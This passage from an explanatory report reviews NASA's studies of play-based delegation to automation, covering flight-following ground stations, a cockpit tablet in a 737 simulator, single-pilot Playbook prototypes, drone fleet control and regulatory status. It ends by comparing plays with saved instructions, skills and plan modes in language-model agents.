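The designers also wrote the plays for the scripted events, so every emergency had a suitable play and the operator only had to recognise it. Real operations would include unscripted emergencies and combinations of emergencies, such as a sick passenger on an aircraft with failed anti-skid brakes. The medical play would favour nearby hospitals, while the brake play would presumably favour long runways. An operator could try to combine the two with the sliders, but might not think of it under pressure.

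A better experiment would have at least three conditions. In the first, operators would use the same planner without plays and set the weights themselves. In the second, they would have plays alone, and in the third, plays with the checklist, factors and sliders. The researchers would include some events without a matching play, and independent dispatchers would score the chosen airports without knowing which condition produced them. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the benefit of plays alone, which is probably less time spent setting weights and a lower risk of forgetting a step. The lavatory fire suggests that plays save less time when their preset weights are poor.

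Shively (2017), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, called the NASA study a proof-of-concept demonstration and wrote that the data suggested "potential advantages and disadvantages". Brandt and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small and said their main purpose was to demonstrate the features and gather feedback. They had already begun moving some of the tools to a tablet for pilots.

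### R-HATS, an agent that carries out the play

In the experiment, the automation could rank airports and draw a route, but the operator always sent the route to the aircraft. Under Miller's scheme, the automation had Approval authority over the diversion.

*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* describes R-HATS, a software agent for the same kind of station. The agent responds to a play by working out which tasks the play requires. It can then carry them out itself "when it is safe and appropriate", including finding diversion airports and sending new routes to the aircraft. UAS Vision, a news site about unmanned aircraft, reported that NASA gave the firm Human Automation Teaming Solutions a $1 million contract for a year's work on R-HATS.

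Airport closures were among the events R-HATS's designers had in mind. Suppose an airport closes while ten flights are heading for it. At the 101 seconds per diversion that participants took in the HAT condition, one operator would need about 17 minutes to reroute them all, and the last aircraft would fly towards the closed airport for most of that time. With R-HATS, the operator could call one play for the closure and let the agent handle the flights.

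Much of the time saved would come from the operator spending less time examining the recommendations. The agent would also have to consider the flights together, because if it ranked airports separately for each of ten flights, it might send them all to the same airport and fill its gates. An operator working through the flights one by one would probably notice this after the third or fourth.

The agent also seems to conflict with NASA's third tenet. Battiste and colleagues write that operators can delegate tasks through plays but that "only the human can execute the final action". Sending a new route to an airliner looks like a final action, although the pilot and air traffic control still have to accept it. Battiste and colleagues also allow the level of automation to change by prior agreement, which could resolve the conflict. An operator could decide before a shift that the agent may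 reroute flights around storms without asking but must get approval for a medical diversion. In Miller's terms, the first would be Inform or Override authority and the second Approval.

Lachter and colleagues regard such agreements as one of the main advantages of plays, because people can settle who does what at a less urgent time. They caution that back-and-forth between operator and automation may not suit urgent situations. That makes the prior agreement more important, and gives a heavy responsibility to whoever defines "safe and appropriate". If the agent makes that judgement during an emergency, the operator no longer controls how much is delegated, and the automation has become adaptive instead of adaptable.

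Lachter and colleagues also sketched a general "HAT agent" that would sit between an operator and any suitable automation. The operator could ask why it recommended something, how two options compared, or what would happen if conditions changed. Each play would record its goal, the risks to that goal and ways to reduce them, and the agent would keep checking for those risks. This would address two weaknesses of the experimental station by showing operators what a play was for and warning them when its goal was threatened, although the warnings would cover only risks that somebody had entered.

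Shively (2017), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, gave October 2017 as the delivery date for a reusable agent of this kind. NASA researchers were still pursuing the idea years later, when Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) simulated an assistant for one person operating several small drones over a wildfire. Neither the sketch nor the description of R-HATS includes measurements of how well operators would supervise an agent that sends routes by itself. The ground-station experiment did not measure this either, because its participants reviewed every diversion before it was sent.

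## What did pilots do with plays on the flight deck?

Airline pilots who tried NASA's plays on a cockpit tablet clearly preferred the version that explained the diversion planner's recommendations, but it did not help them resolve emergencies faster or reduce the workload they reported. Five of the 12 pilots never used the sliders for changing the planner's priorities, and in the most serious emergencies they often rejected its first choice. In a separate evaluation of another Playbook prototype, 20 pilots were willing to hand most of their tasks to an automated co-pilot but preferred to fly with a human one.

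### A tablet in a 737 simulator

After the ground-station study, the researchers adapted its tools for a tablet, which they mounted on the left wall of a Boeing 737 simulator at the University of Iowa. Members of the research team in Long Beach, California, played the dispatchers and air traffic controllers over a network. *Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming in Cockpit Applications* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2018) reports how the pilots used the tablet.

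All 12 pilots were flying for a major US airline, ten as first officers and two as captains. Cover, Reichlen and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* that all were currently qualified on Boeing aircraft, but only one on the 737. The others may have had to get used to the cockpit as well as the tablet.

Each pilot flew six scenarios, three with the fuller interface (the HAT condition) and three with a reduced one. Each set contained one low-severity, one moderate-severity and one high-severity event. Half the pilots started with the fuller interface, and no pilot flew the same scenario twice.

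About four minutes into a flight, a problem arose, usually with an alert on the tablet. The pilot acknowledged the alert and called the matching play by touch or voice. The planner, which ranks airports by weighted factors, then offered four diversion options. In a medical emergency, a researcher playing a flight attendant told the pilot about the problem. The pilot could consult dispatch about weather and airports, and needed clearance from air traffic control for any change of route.

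| | HAT condition | No HAT condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | Yes | Yes |
| Four recommended diversions | Yes | Yes |
| Risk rating and the factors behind each recommendation | Yes | No |
| Sliders to change the weights and ask again | Yes | No |
| Checklist | On the tablet, with some steps done by the automation | On paper, in the aircraft's handbook |

Both conditions had plays, so the experiment has the same limitation as the ground-station study. It compares packages of aids rather than flying with and without plays.

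### What changed and what did not

Pilots took almost the same time to resolve an event in both conditions. The workload and situation awareness ratings they gave after every flight did not differ significantly between conditions. Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots' trust ratings did not differ either.

Participants in the earlier ground-station study took 37.5 seconds longer per diversion with the fuller interface. The two results may be compatible, because that study timed individual diversions and the tablet study timed whole events. Cover and colleagues report that scenarios typically lasted 15 to 20 minutes and a few ran past 30. An event could therefore take more than ten minutes, and an extra half minute of reading would be hard to detect among the differences between pilots.

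With the fuller interface, the pilots spent about 47 percent of the event looking at the tablet and 10 percent looking at paper documents, compared with 34 and 18 percent with the reduced interface. Most of the 13-point difference in tablet time probably reflects the checklist's move from paper to the screen.

The other five points most likely came from the flight instruments. If the pilots looked only at the tablet, documents and instruments, the instruments' share fell from about 48 to about 43 percent. Strybel and colleagues mention less time on the instruments in their discussion, but their test found no significant difference. A drop would matter for reduced-crew flight because a pilot flying alone has nobody else to watch the instruments while they read a table of airports.

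Event severity also affected the pilots' attention. They spent the largest share of their time on the tablet during moderately severe events, and looked at the instruments less. In low- and high-severity events, the balance was about the same.

### Why did pilots prefer an interface that didn't speed them up?

At the end of the study day, the pilots compared the two conditions on a scale where 5 meant no preference. Matessa, Vu and colleagues report in *Using Distributed Simulation to Investigate Human-Autonomy Teaming* that the pilots significantly preferred the HAT condition for workload, efficiency, combining information and keeping up with important tasks. They had no significant preference for situation awareness. They also agreed that they would like such a planner on real flights.

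The pilots said the fuller interface was better for their workload, although they had not rated their workload lower when using it. One told the researchers that "HAT made a 75% reduction in workload", but the ratings show no reduction of that size. When Cover and colleagues divided the pilots by flying experience, workload ratings in both groups were, if anything, generally higher with the fuller interface. Matessa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that measures of workload were lower with HAT features. The ground-station study gives some support for that conclusion, but the cockpit ratings do not.

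A preference and a measurement might disagree because they answer different questions. A workload rating describes one flight, and after a fire it mostly reflects the difficulty of dealing with the fire. A direct comparison cancels out the difficulty of the events and may pick up a small advantage that separate ratings miss. The two might also disagree because the pilots, as on the ground station, could easily guess which version the designers favoured.

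The tablet may also have changed the pilots' work without reducing it. Pilots with the reduced interface had to find the handbook, locate the right checklist and work through it, often with the book on their lap. Pilots with the tablet avoided that search but had to read factors and consider weights. Reading a table may be more agreeable than leafing through a handbook during an emergency, even if it takes as long.

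Many pilots told Cover and colleagues that the tools were useful for confirming what they already planned to do, which suggests another explanation. Confirmation can make a pilot more comfortable with a decision without changing it or speeding it up. It helps if the pilot was unsure, but it adds little safety if the pilot and the planner rely on the same faulty weather data.

The study also did not measure some of the most likely benefits. An electronic checklist should mainly prevent missed steps, which timing and workload questionnaires don't measure. Battiste and colleagues report that pilots found the planner's information similar to what a dispatcher would give them, which made coordinating with dispatch easier and quicker. Dispatchers would also save some time and effort, but researchers played the dispatchers in this study.

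An airline choosing between two tools that perform equally well could sensibly buy the one its pilots prefer, since they are more likely to use it. But the preference of 12 pilots is weak evidence that a tool would let one pilot do the work of two. For that, the tool would have to reduce workload or improve decisions.

Battiste and colleagues overstate the results when they write that HAT features produce more trust in automation when trust is appropriate and less when it is not. To test that claim, researchers would have to make the planner right on some flights and wrong on others, then measure whether pilots trusted it more when it was right. The tablet study varied how serious the emergencies were, but not whether the planner was right.

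### The sliders that pilots left alone

NASA's designers meant the sliders to let the pilot and planner communicate in both directions. Five of the 12 pilots never moved a slider, and Strybel and colleagues write that two more moved sliders in only one scenario.

Three pilots used the sliders in low-severity events, six in moderate ones and four in severe ones, for a total of 13 of the 36 flights on which sliders were available. One of the published counts is probably wrong, because three pilots used the sliders at every level, which would leave four occasional users rather than two. On the ground station, by contrast, five of six participants had adjusted the weights for a single event, the lavatory fire.

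Strybel and colleagues suggest one explanation is that the pilots received only minimal training on the tools. This is plausible. Ground-station participants had about three and a half hours of training and no aircraft to fly. Alvarez, who worked on the tablet study, also concluded in later work that this kind of teaming may require longer training. The pilots' request for better labels on the points along each slider is consistent with this explanation, because a pilot who can't tell what moving a slider halfway would do has good reason not to experiment during an emergency.

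However, training does not fully explain why pilots didn't use the sliders more. A pilot who agrees with the recommendation has no need to change the weights, and most pilots accepted the planner's first choice in low-severity events, when they used the sliders least. In those cases, leaving the sliders alone would suggest that the play's preset weights were good enough. To test the training explanation, researchers could give a second group several hours of practice. If trained pilots who disagreed with the planner still ignored the sliders, the designers would need a different control.

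Pilots could instead state the reason for their disagreement in words, such as "the runway is too short". The pilots did ask more generally to use natural language, because the tablet recognised only a fixed set of voice commands and they had to consult a laminated card to remember them. Cover and colleagues also report requests for finger gestures to zoom the map, and for the tablet to switch pages by itself when a pilot asked aloud for a chart.

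The most revealing request concerned the weather. The planner accounted for storms, but the tablet's traffic map did not show them, so pilots sometimes questioned a route that seemed to avoid clear sky. A table of factors and weights explained how the planner compared airports, but it left out what pilots needed to judge the path. Designers could easily overlook this gap if they treat transparency as something an interface either has or lacks.

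### Turning down the planner's first choice

As events became more severe, pilots accepted the top recommendation less often. In high-severity events they chose it on four of 12 flights with the fuller interface and six of 12 with the reduced one. They rejected all four recommendations on four flights with the fuller interface and three with the reduced one.

Strybel and colleagues suggest that transparency may matter less when a pilot has to decide quickly, as with a medical emergency or a fire in the wheel well. Time pressure could stop a pilot from reading a table, but it is a poorer explanation for rejecting the planner's advice, since the quickest response would be to accept the first airport on the list. Acceptance also fell without the explanations, so the explanations cannot have caused the fall. The difference between four and six acceptances is too small to interpret, because by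 Fisher's exact test a gap at least that large would arise by chance about two times in three.

The pilots may have been more careful when more was at stake. Airline pilots train for fires and have firm ideas about where to land in one, but they may accept any reasonable airport after a minor fault. The planner's advice may also have been worse in the severe cases, which would have made rejecting it the right decision. Each level of severity had only two events, so one play with badly chosen weights could produce much of the pattern. Neither this study nor the ground-station study scored the airports independently, which could have settled the question.

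Pilots used the sliders and looked at the tablet most in moderate events. They may have adjusted the weights mainly when they had both a reason to and enough time, since mild events gave them little reason and severe events left them less time. The slider counts fit this explanation but are too small to confirm it, and the severity of an event is only a rough guide to how much time a pilot has.

Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023), in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming*, report a different result about transparency under pressure. They summarise their 44-participant test of an automated assistant for a simulated Mars station. One version reported the assistant's actions through a single text and audio panel, and the other also showed them graphically throughout the interface. Participants resolved events faster with the single panel when they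 had little to do, but faster with the graphical version when they were busy, because they didn't have to stop and work out what the assistant was doing.

Transparency therefore seems able to save time in a busy period if people can take in the information at a glance. The Mars assistant displayed its actions, whereas the tablet displayed a table of reasons, which takes longer to read. NASA's pilots might have made more use of a one-line reason for the top-ranked airport, with the full table available on request.

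### Were the questionnaires too blunt?

Another explanation from Strybel and colleagues is that the questionnaires could not detect subtle changes in workload and situation awareness. This explanation has to be considered separately for each of the two questionnaires.

On the workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, pilots gave severe events an average of about 46 points and low- and moderate-severity events about 33, so it evidently could detect differences in workload for these pilots in this simulator. It could still have missed a difference of a few points between interfaces, but a difference that small would not support the claim that the tools greatly reduced workload. Ratings in Cover and colleagues' two groups tended to be higher with the tools, so a more sensitive questionnaire might even have found a small increase.

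The explanation is stronger for situation awareness, because that questionnaire showed no significant effect of severity either, though a severe emergency might be expected to make a situation harder to follow. It also measures only how aware people feel. Pausing the simulator to question the pilots would have been a better test.

Cover and colleagues found that the seven pilots with more than 10,000 flying hours reported a lower overall workload than the five with fewer (p = .026). The more experienced group rated their awareness highest with the fuller interface. The researchers rightly present these findings as a reason for further work. They chose the division after examining the data, and their analysis counted several flights by the same pilot as separate observations, which overstates the certainty.

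### What time on the tablet says about workload

Strybel and colleagues also found that, in the HAT condition, pilots who spent a larger share of an event on the tablet reported lower workload and better situation awareness. With the reduced interface, tablet time was unrelated to either. The researchers infer that differences in how much pilots used the tools may have hidden a benefit.

The correlation has at least two other explanations. Low workload could cause the tablet use, because a pilot who is coping easily has time to read the tablet, while one who is struggling to keep the aircraft on course has to watch the instruments. Or a trait of the pilot, such as experience, could produce both. The experienced pilots reported less workload overall, and if they also explored the tablet more, the correlation would appear even if the tools had no effect.

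The lack of such a relationship in the reduced condition gives Strybel and colleagues some support, because a pilot who is coping easily should have looked at the tablet more in that condition too. But the reduced tablet had much less to read, so pilots may have spent their spare time on other things. To establish a difference between the two conditions, the researchers would also have to test the two correlations against each other. It isn't enough that only one was significant, particularly with 12 pilots.

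The relationship was also weak. Pilots who felt less burdened tended to feel more aware, so the researchers separated the two ratings statistically. The remaining correlation between tablet time and workload was −0.28, which was only marginally significant and means that tablet time alone accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in workload. A correlation that small would not approach significance with 12 observations, so the analysis probably counted each of the 36 flights separately, which again overstates the certainty.

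To find out whether using the tools lowers workload, researchers could ask half the pilots to use the tablet for every event and let the others choose whether to use it. If the first group reported less workload in events of the same severity, having spare time to use the tablet could not explain the difference.

### A Playbook for a pilot flying alone

*Evaluation of Playbook Delegation Approach in Human-Autonomy Teaming for Single Pilot Operations* (Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa, 2021) describes a prototype in which a lone pilot shared tasks, authority and responsibility for the flight with an automated co-pilot. The pilot directed the co-pilot through a Playbook interface. The pilot could call a play and modify it together with the automation, so the two could change who did what during the flight.

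The design came from an analysis of how two pilots work together today. *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations* (2021), by the same researchers, distinguishes two plans for smaller crews. In reduced-crew operations, one pilot flies while the other rests outside the cockpit and returns if the workload becomes high. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board. The researchers interviewed four licensed pilots, mapped the decisions a crew makes during a flight and marked the points where removing one pilot would break the process.

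Two pilots can each see whether the other is well. With a lone pilot, the automation would need some way to check whether the pilot is incapacitated or performing badly, and the division of tasks would have to change if so. The analysis produced 33 requirements, covering coordination, the allocation of tasks and authority, displays, training and regulation. A Playbook meets some of these directly, since a play states who does what. Checking on the pilot is harder to handle through plays, because an incapacitated pilot cannot call one.

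Twenty pilots then tried the prototype in a flight simulator. According to Tokadlı and colleagues, the pilots preferred the Playbook interface because it let them collaborate better with the automated co-pilot. They used it both to give the co-pilot orders and to see what it was doing and why. The interviews also highlighted the importance of human-like communication with the automation when making decisions.

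### Supervisors who still wanted a co-pilot

The pilots felt that they had become supervisors. Tokadlı and Dorneich report that the pilots were willing to give the automated co-pilot as many tasks as possible while they monitored it and the flight. With most tasks delegated, they did not expect their workload to be much higher than in a two-pilot cockpit.

That impression is encouraging for single-pilot flight, but it comes from a simulator session with a new tool, and monitoring feels easy when nothing goes wrong. Delegating nearly everything could also bring back the out-of-the-loop problem that plays were meant to reduce. To test this, researchers could make the automated co-pilot fail in the middle of a play and measure how long the pilot takes to notice.

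Some pilots changed their minds about working with automation after the experiment. They preferred the Playbook as a way to work with it, but still preferred a human co-pilot to automation, no matter how they directed it.

The interviews before the experiment help explain why. Pilots can assume a certain level of judgement in any colleague because airline training guarantees it, but they have no similar basis for assessing a machine's. The pilots interviewed also wanted the automated co-pilot to take a fuller part in decisions, as a human would. A play gives the pilot a quick way to assign work, but it does not question the plan or mention something nobody asked about, as a good colleague may. Such unrequested help is an example of what Johnson and colleagues call soft dependence.

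Zhang and colleagues (2021), whose work Tokadlı and Dorneich review, similarly found that pilots wanted final authority over an automated assistant and the ability to intervene at any time. The pilots also saw value in mutual monitoring, with the pilot watching for faulty sensors and the automation tracking the pilot's progress through procedures. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* describes pilot acceptance as a critical human-factors challenge for flights with smaller crews, even as technical progress makes them look more feasible.

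Tokadlı and Dorneich conclude that an automated teammate should have more human-like characteristics, including conversation, social skills and gestures. The pilots asked for a more human-like appearance. They also had trouble telling "autonomy" from ordinary automation, which the researchers attribute to the lack of such characteristics. A simpler explanation is that there was little difference to notice, since Tokadlı and Dorneich themselves write that today's automated systems are not yet sophisticated enough to count as true teammates.

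Making the automation seem more human could also mislead pilots about what it can do. In a survey that Tokadlı and Dorneich cite, people judged whether robots suited jobs more by their appearance than by their capabilities. Tokadlı and Dorneich also warn that people trust and use a system less when it falls short of the expectations it has raised. An automated co-pilot with a friendly voice and weak judgement might win a pilot's trust on routine flights, then lose it in the first emergency. A plain list of plays gives the pilot a clearer idea of which tasks the automation can perform, with less suggestion of a personality.

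## Have plays moved from simulators into flight operations?

NASA's later publications do not mention any use of its play-calling prototypes in routine flight operations. In slides from 2019, NASA listed its experience with plays as simulations and the live demonstrations of 2009 and 2011, then proposed more research. A company or a military unit could be using plays without publishing anything about it. But an airline would need its regulator's approval for a tool that sends new routes to aircraft and would have to train people to use it, which would probably leave a public trace.

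### From one airliner to hundreds of drones

NASA carried parts of the prototypes over to "m:N" control, in which *m* operators share responsibility for *N* vehicles. Its 2019 slides on the subject include the layout of the ground station for reduced crews. NASA was then working with two companies developing autonomous cars, and on food delivery and small delivery drones. The initial goal was one operator for four vehicles, and the long-term goal was four operators for 400.

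NASA named three quantities that determine how many vehicles people can handle, and what it expected to improve each one.

| Quantity | Meaning | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | How long a vehicle can go without attention | Automation and working agreements |
| Service time | How long the operator must then spend on it | Contingency management and the playbook |
| Distribution | Presumably, how evenly the demands for attention are spread over time | Displays that predict the coming workload |

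NASA paired the playbook with contingency management, the handling of events that upset the plan. Automation would fly the normal mission, and the operator would call a play when something went wrong. Plays therefore had a narrower role than in the 2002 Playbook, where one play could organise an entire mission.

The long-term goal of four operators for 400 vehicles depends heavily on the automation. By the fan-out formula, one operator can handle 100 vehicles only if the neglect time is 99 times the service time. If each problem takes a minute to handle, a drone must fly for 99 minutes between problems. A play that cuts the minute to ten seconds reduces this to 16.5 minutes, which is still demanding in bad weather.

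Problems often affect many drones at once. Suppose a storm affects 20 drones and one operator deals with them in turn. The last drone waits 19 minutes for attention if each takes a minute, and just over three minutes if each takes ten seconds. A single play for all 20 would remove the queue. NASA proposed "plays for network wide events" in a possible collaboration with Loon, Alphabet's internet-balloon company, but Alphabet announced in January 2021 that it was closing Loon. A fleet-wide play would raise the level of aggregation in Miller's scheme, and a badly chosen one would send the whole fleet the wrong way.

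Having four operators share 400 vehicles also has an advantage over giving each operator 100. If an emergency occupies one operator completely, the other three can divide the remaining 399 vehicles, about 133 each. NASA's earlier ground-station work had found a need for this kind of handover.

The other element of the plan, working agreements, settles in advance what the automation may do by itself. NASA described a software agent with three ways of acting:

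- "Auto": it carries out a solution and informs the operator.
- "Veto": it presents a solution and carries it out unless the operator intervenes.
- "Select": it presents several options and the operator chooses.

These correspond roughly to Miller's Inform, Override and Approval levels of authority. NASA called working agreements "a path to full autonomy" because the task structure can stay the same while people do less of the work as the automation improves and trust in it grows. But growing trust is a poor reason to move a task from Select to Auto, because it may be complacency. A record of how often operators rejected the agent's first option would be better evidence, provided they had examined the options.

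By 2022, NASA was also considering large cargo aircraft. *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report* (Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie, 2023) describes discussions with 13 experts about remote pilots who would each handle several aircraft. The group included cargo pilots, military drone pilots, a dispatcher and six retired air traffic controllers. Both pilots and controllers ranked predictability among the most important considerations. They also thought a remote pilot could handle fewer aircraft as the situation became more complex, and preferred that remote pilots sit together, with support staff nearby.

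The controllers' concern adds the controller's side to the trade-off between workload and unpredictability, which Miller and Parasuraman described from the operator's side. A play that lets the planner choose the route can surprise the controller as well as the operator, and the controller has not chosen to delegate anything. In busy airspace, each open choice in a play may need a clearance before the aircraft can act on it, which would reduce the time saved. However, these were opinions about a job that did not yet exist, and nobody controlled an aircraft during the discussions.

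### What NASA researchers want shown first

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, is a NASA-led conference paper from May 2025 on electric air taxis that take off and land vertically. Their automation would take over some decisions that pilots now make. The paper is about human-machine teaming in general, but its conditions for accepting a new arrangement as safe would apply to plays too:

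- Designers must state clearly how person and machine divide a task, because otherwise nobody can specify how the system has to behave.
- The combined behaviour must be predictable.
- The person must have enough situation awareness, time and skill to intervene.
- Researchers must understand what people now contribute to safety before designers reassign their tasks.
- Designers need a repeatable method for comparing different divisions of work.

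Plays do well on the first condition because a play can specify who does what. Predictability is harder because a play deliberately leaves some choices open. US rules for large aeroplanes already require equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene, and Neogi and colleagues point out that these rules are based on the assumption that the aircraft is the pilot's tool. A designer could argue that a play's limits are predictable even if the exact route is not, but a regulator would have to decide whether that is enough.

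The simulator evidence leaves a gap on the condition about intervening, because NASA's experiments with plays did not measure how quickly an operator notices that a running play has gone wrong. Engineers assessing an aircraft's hazards often count on the crew to deal with a failure. Neogi and colleagues warn that this may not be reasonable if the pilot has too little time or awareness, or has lost the necessary skill. Engineers can usually draw on long experience of how pilots react, but a new division of work has no such history and needs its own studies.

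A more basic problem is that play-based delegation adds monitoring work. Neogi and colleagues describe an "authority-responsibility mismatch", in which one party may act but another is responsible for the result and therefore has to monitor. Play-based delegation creates this mismatch by design, because the operator gives away authority and keeps responsibility.

Researchers at Penn State simulated the effect for a drone delivery service with five vehicles making 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a deteriorating battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. They varied who had which information and when the checks took place. No form of monitoring was perfect, and monitoring added to the workload. As workload rose, checks came too late to help. A missed check usually goes unnoticed when nothing goes wrong, so airlines train crews to treat monitoring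 as an explicit duty. The study used a computer model of the work instead of human operators, so it is better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they would.

Iowa State researchers found that mathematical safety checks of such designs cannot cover a dangerous scenario that is missing from the model, which was also a limit of the early Playbook's "provably correct plans".

Because no analysis will find every hazard, Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new forms of teaming in stages. They suggest starting with work such as fighting wildfires and hurricane relief, where the public benefit justifies more risk, and collecting data that could reveal problems before an accident. Control of several aircraft by one person is already being introduced gradually. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it for some small drones, through case-by-case waivers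 rather than a general rule.

### Reduced crews and the regulators

As of late 2026, neither European nor US regulators have approved single-pilot airline flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says European rules require two pilots at the controls of all commercial turbojets and any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. After a research project on leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise, EASA concluded that safety equivalent to two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, and that new cockpit technology must first be proven in two-pilot flight. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the related rulemaking task, now about "smart cockpits", as on hold. In the United States, the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that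 in September the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly these business jets, citing accident data and widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions.

Better plays would not address most of EASA's concerns, which were pilot incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, physiological needs and the loss of cross-checks between pilots. A planner could take over some cross-checks, such as testing whether a route leaves enough fuel, but it would not wake a resting pilot faster. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, summarises simulator experiments in which crews found it hard to work as a team again when an emergency ended one pilot's rest early. The pilot flying had to brief the other while dealing with the emergency. A play that displayed its goal and completed steps might shorten that briefing, but nobody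 has tested this. Rutten and colleagues also could not estimate how much manufacturers' own support systems would help, because the manufacturers had not given them details.

EASA is also writing rules for artificial intelligence in aviation, with decisions on the general requirements scheduled for 2027. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular domains. Because the rules build on EASA's guidance for machine learning, they would probably cover a system that learned which play to recommend, but may largely exclude a library of hand-written plays with a conventional planner.

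In *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations*, Puca and Guglieri (2024) found that single-pilot flight was still mostly limited to private and military aviation, and that its feasibility for airlines remained in dispute. They contrast "hybrid" ground operators, who dispatch many flights and also act as a second pilot when needed, with specialists who only help aircraft in trouble. Hybrids cost less but risk overload and losing track of their other flights. NASA's ground-station operator was close to the hybrid type.

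### What already resembles a play

Pilots and air traffic managers have long used prepared plans with short names. A checklist sets out the steps for a known situation, such as preparing to land. A quick-reference handbook collects the checklists for abnormal situations, such as an engine fire. The FAA's National Playbook contains reroutes that air traffic facilities have coordinated in advance, mainly for severe weather. When storms block a busy corridor, traffic managers can choose a named play and send out its routes instead of negotiating each one from scratch.

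| In service | What it shares with a play | What a delegation interface adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A fixed goal and a known order of steps | Automation that carries out steps, and a choice of how much to hand over |
| Quick-reference handbook | A library from which the crew picks a plan for an abnormal event | A planner that adapts the plan to the flight and reports conflicts |
| National Playbook | Named plans that many people know, with agreed routes | A task model in which one command can direct a vehicle's automation as well as its route |

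The National Playbook is the closest relative of play-based delegation in how people use it. One name conveys a complicated plan to many people, as a football call does, and planners work out the details in advance, when they are less busy. But its plays are instructions between people, so an airline dispatcher still has to work out whether a particular flight has enough fuel for the longer route. A delegation interface would make that check before accepting the command. Traffic managers can choose a different play or amend a route, but they cannot grant the software Full authority over one part of the plan and keep Approval over another.

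Checklists are different because they direct the person. The crew reads what to do in the handbook and then does it, so the pilots see each step as it happens. Some electronic checklists on modern airliners automate part of this by detecting that a pilot has moved a switch and marking the step complete. NASA's tablet went further and performed some steps itself. That saves work, but it gives pilots fewer chances to notice that the procedure does not suit the fault.

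Experience with checklists is better evidence than the simulator studies of how often a prepared library falls short. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 FAA report on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents. No checklist or procedure covered the malfunction in more than 45 percent of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents. The sample overstates how often procedures are missing in ordinary flying, because a fault that a checklist resolves easily seldom becomes a major incident. It also leaves out accidents in which pilots had no procedure and failed to improvise one.

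Airline procedures have been revised for decades, and a new play library would start with far less experience behind it. The library would probably have gaps. A planner could fill some of them by combining known tasks in new ways, but the operator would have to handle the rest without a play.

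## What corresponds to a play in a language-model agent?

The closest match to a play is a saved set of instructions that a person invokes by a short name. Some developers call it a playbook. The main difference is that a language model reads these instructions as ordinary text, and no separate planner checks whether they are feasible.

### How an agent works on a task

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a company's order database. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company first published in December 2024, describes the usual design as a model using tools in a loop. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived cracked:

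1. The agent receives the message and a goal, along with descriptions of the tools it can use.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, perhaps to look up the order.
3. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model chooses another step. If the order number doesn't exist, it might search by email address instead.
5. The loop ends when the model finishes, asks a person for help or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

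The plan is also text. The model may list the steps before it starts or choose each one as it goes, and it revises the plan by writing a new one. One model often does the work of both the Playbook's planner and its event handler.

### Instructions that resemble plays

Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. In a *workflow*, a developer's code sets the steps. For example, a model drafts an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and a model then writes the document. This workflow is closer to a script than to a play, because the model can't skip a step or substitute another method.

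A *skill* is a folder of instructions for an agent. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The agent loads only these at the start, which take up about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill, and reads the rest if it decides that the skill is relevant. According to Brainwires, a software project that uses the format, Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open specification in December 2025. Because the agent picks the skill, this resembles the "play delegation" level on the scale that van Tuijn and colleagues used for uncrewed boats.

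A user of the coding agent Devin can call a playbook by typing a short name such as "!data-tutorial", which attaches it to the session, according to Cognition's *Creating Playbooks* in Devin's documentation. Cognition advises against making tasks too specific because that can reduce the agent's ability to solve problems. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, similarly describes its playbooks as "flexible guides" rather than strict rules.

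A person can also edit a plan the agent has drafted for a single task. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In "plan mode", Claude reads the files and writes a plan, but normally cannot change the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can ask for changes or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

Some agents write their own playbooks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that keeps a list of short entries, each containing a strategy, a concept or a common mistake. One model role attempts a task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into entries. ACE also counts how often the model marked each entry helpful or harmful.

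Ordinary code merges the new entries into the list, because a model that rewrites an entire long text tends to shorten it. In a test of an earlier method, a playbook shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored without a playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes letting the agent revise its method of writing instructions as well as the instructions.

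| Form and example | What is fixed | What is left open | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow: outline, check, document | The order of steps and the check | The wording of the outline and document | The developer, by editing the code |
| Skill: "pdf-processing" | The name, the description and any scripts | How the agent follows the instructions, and usually when | Anyone who can edit the folder |
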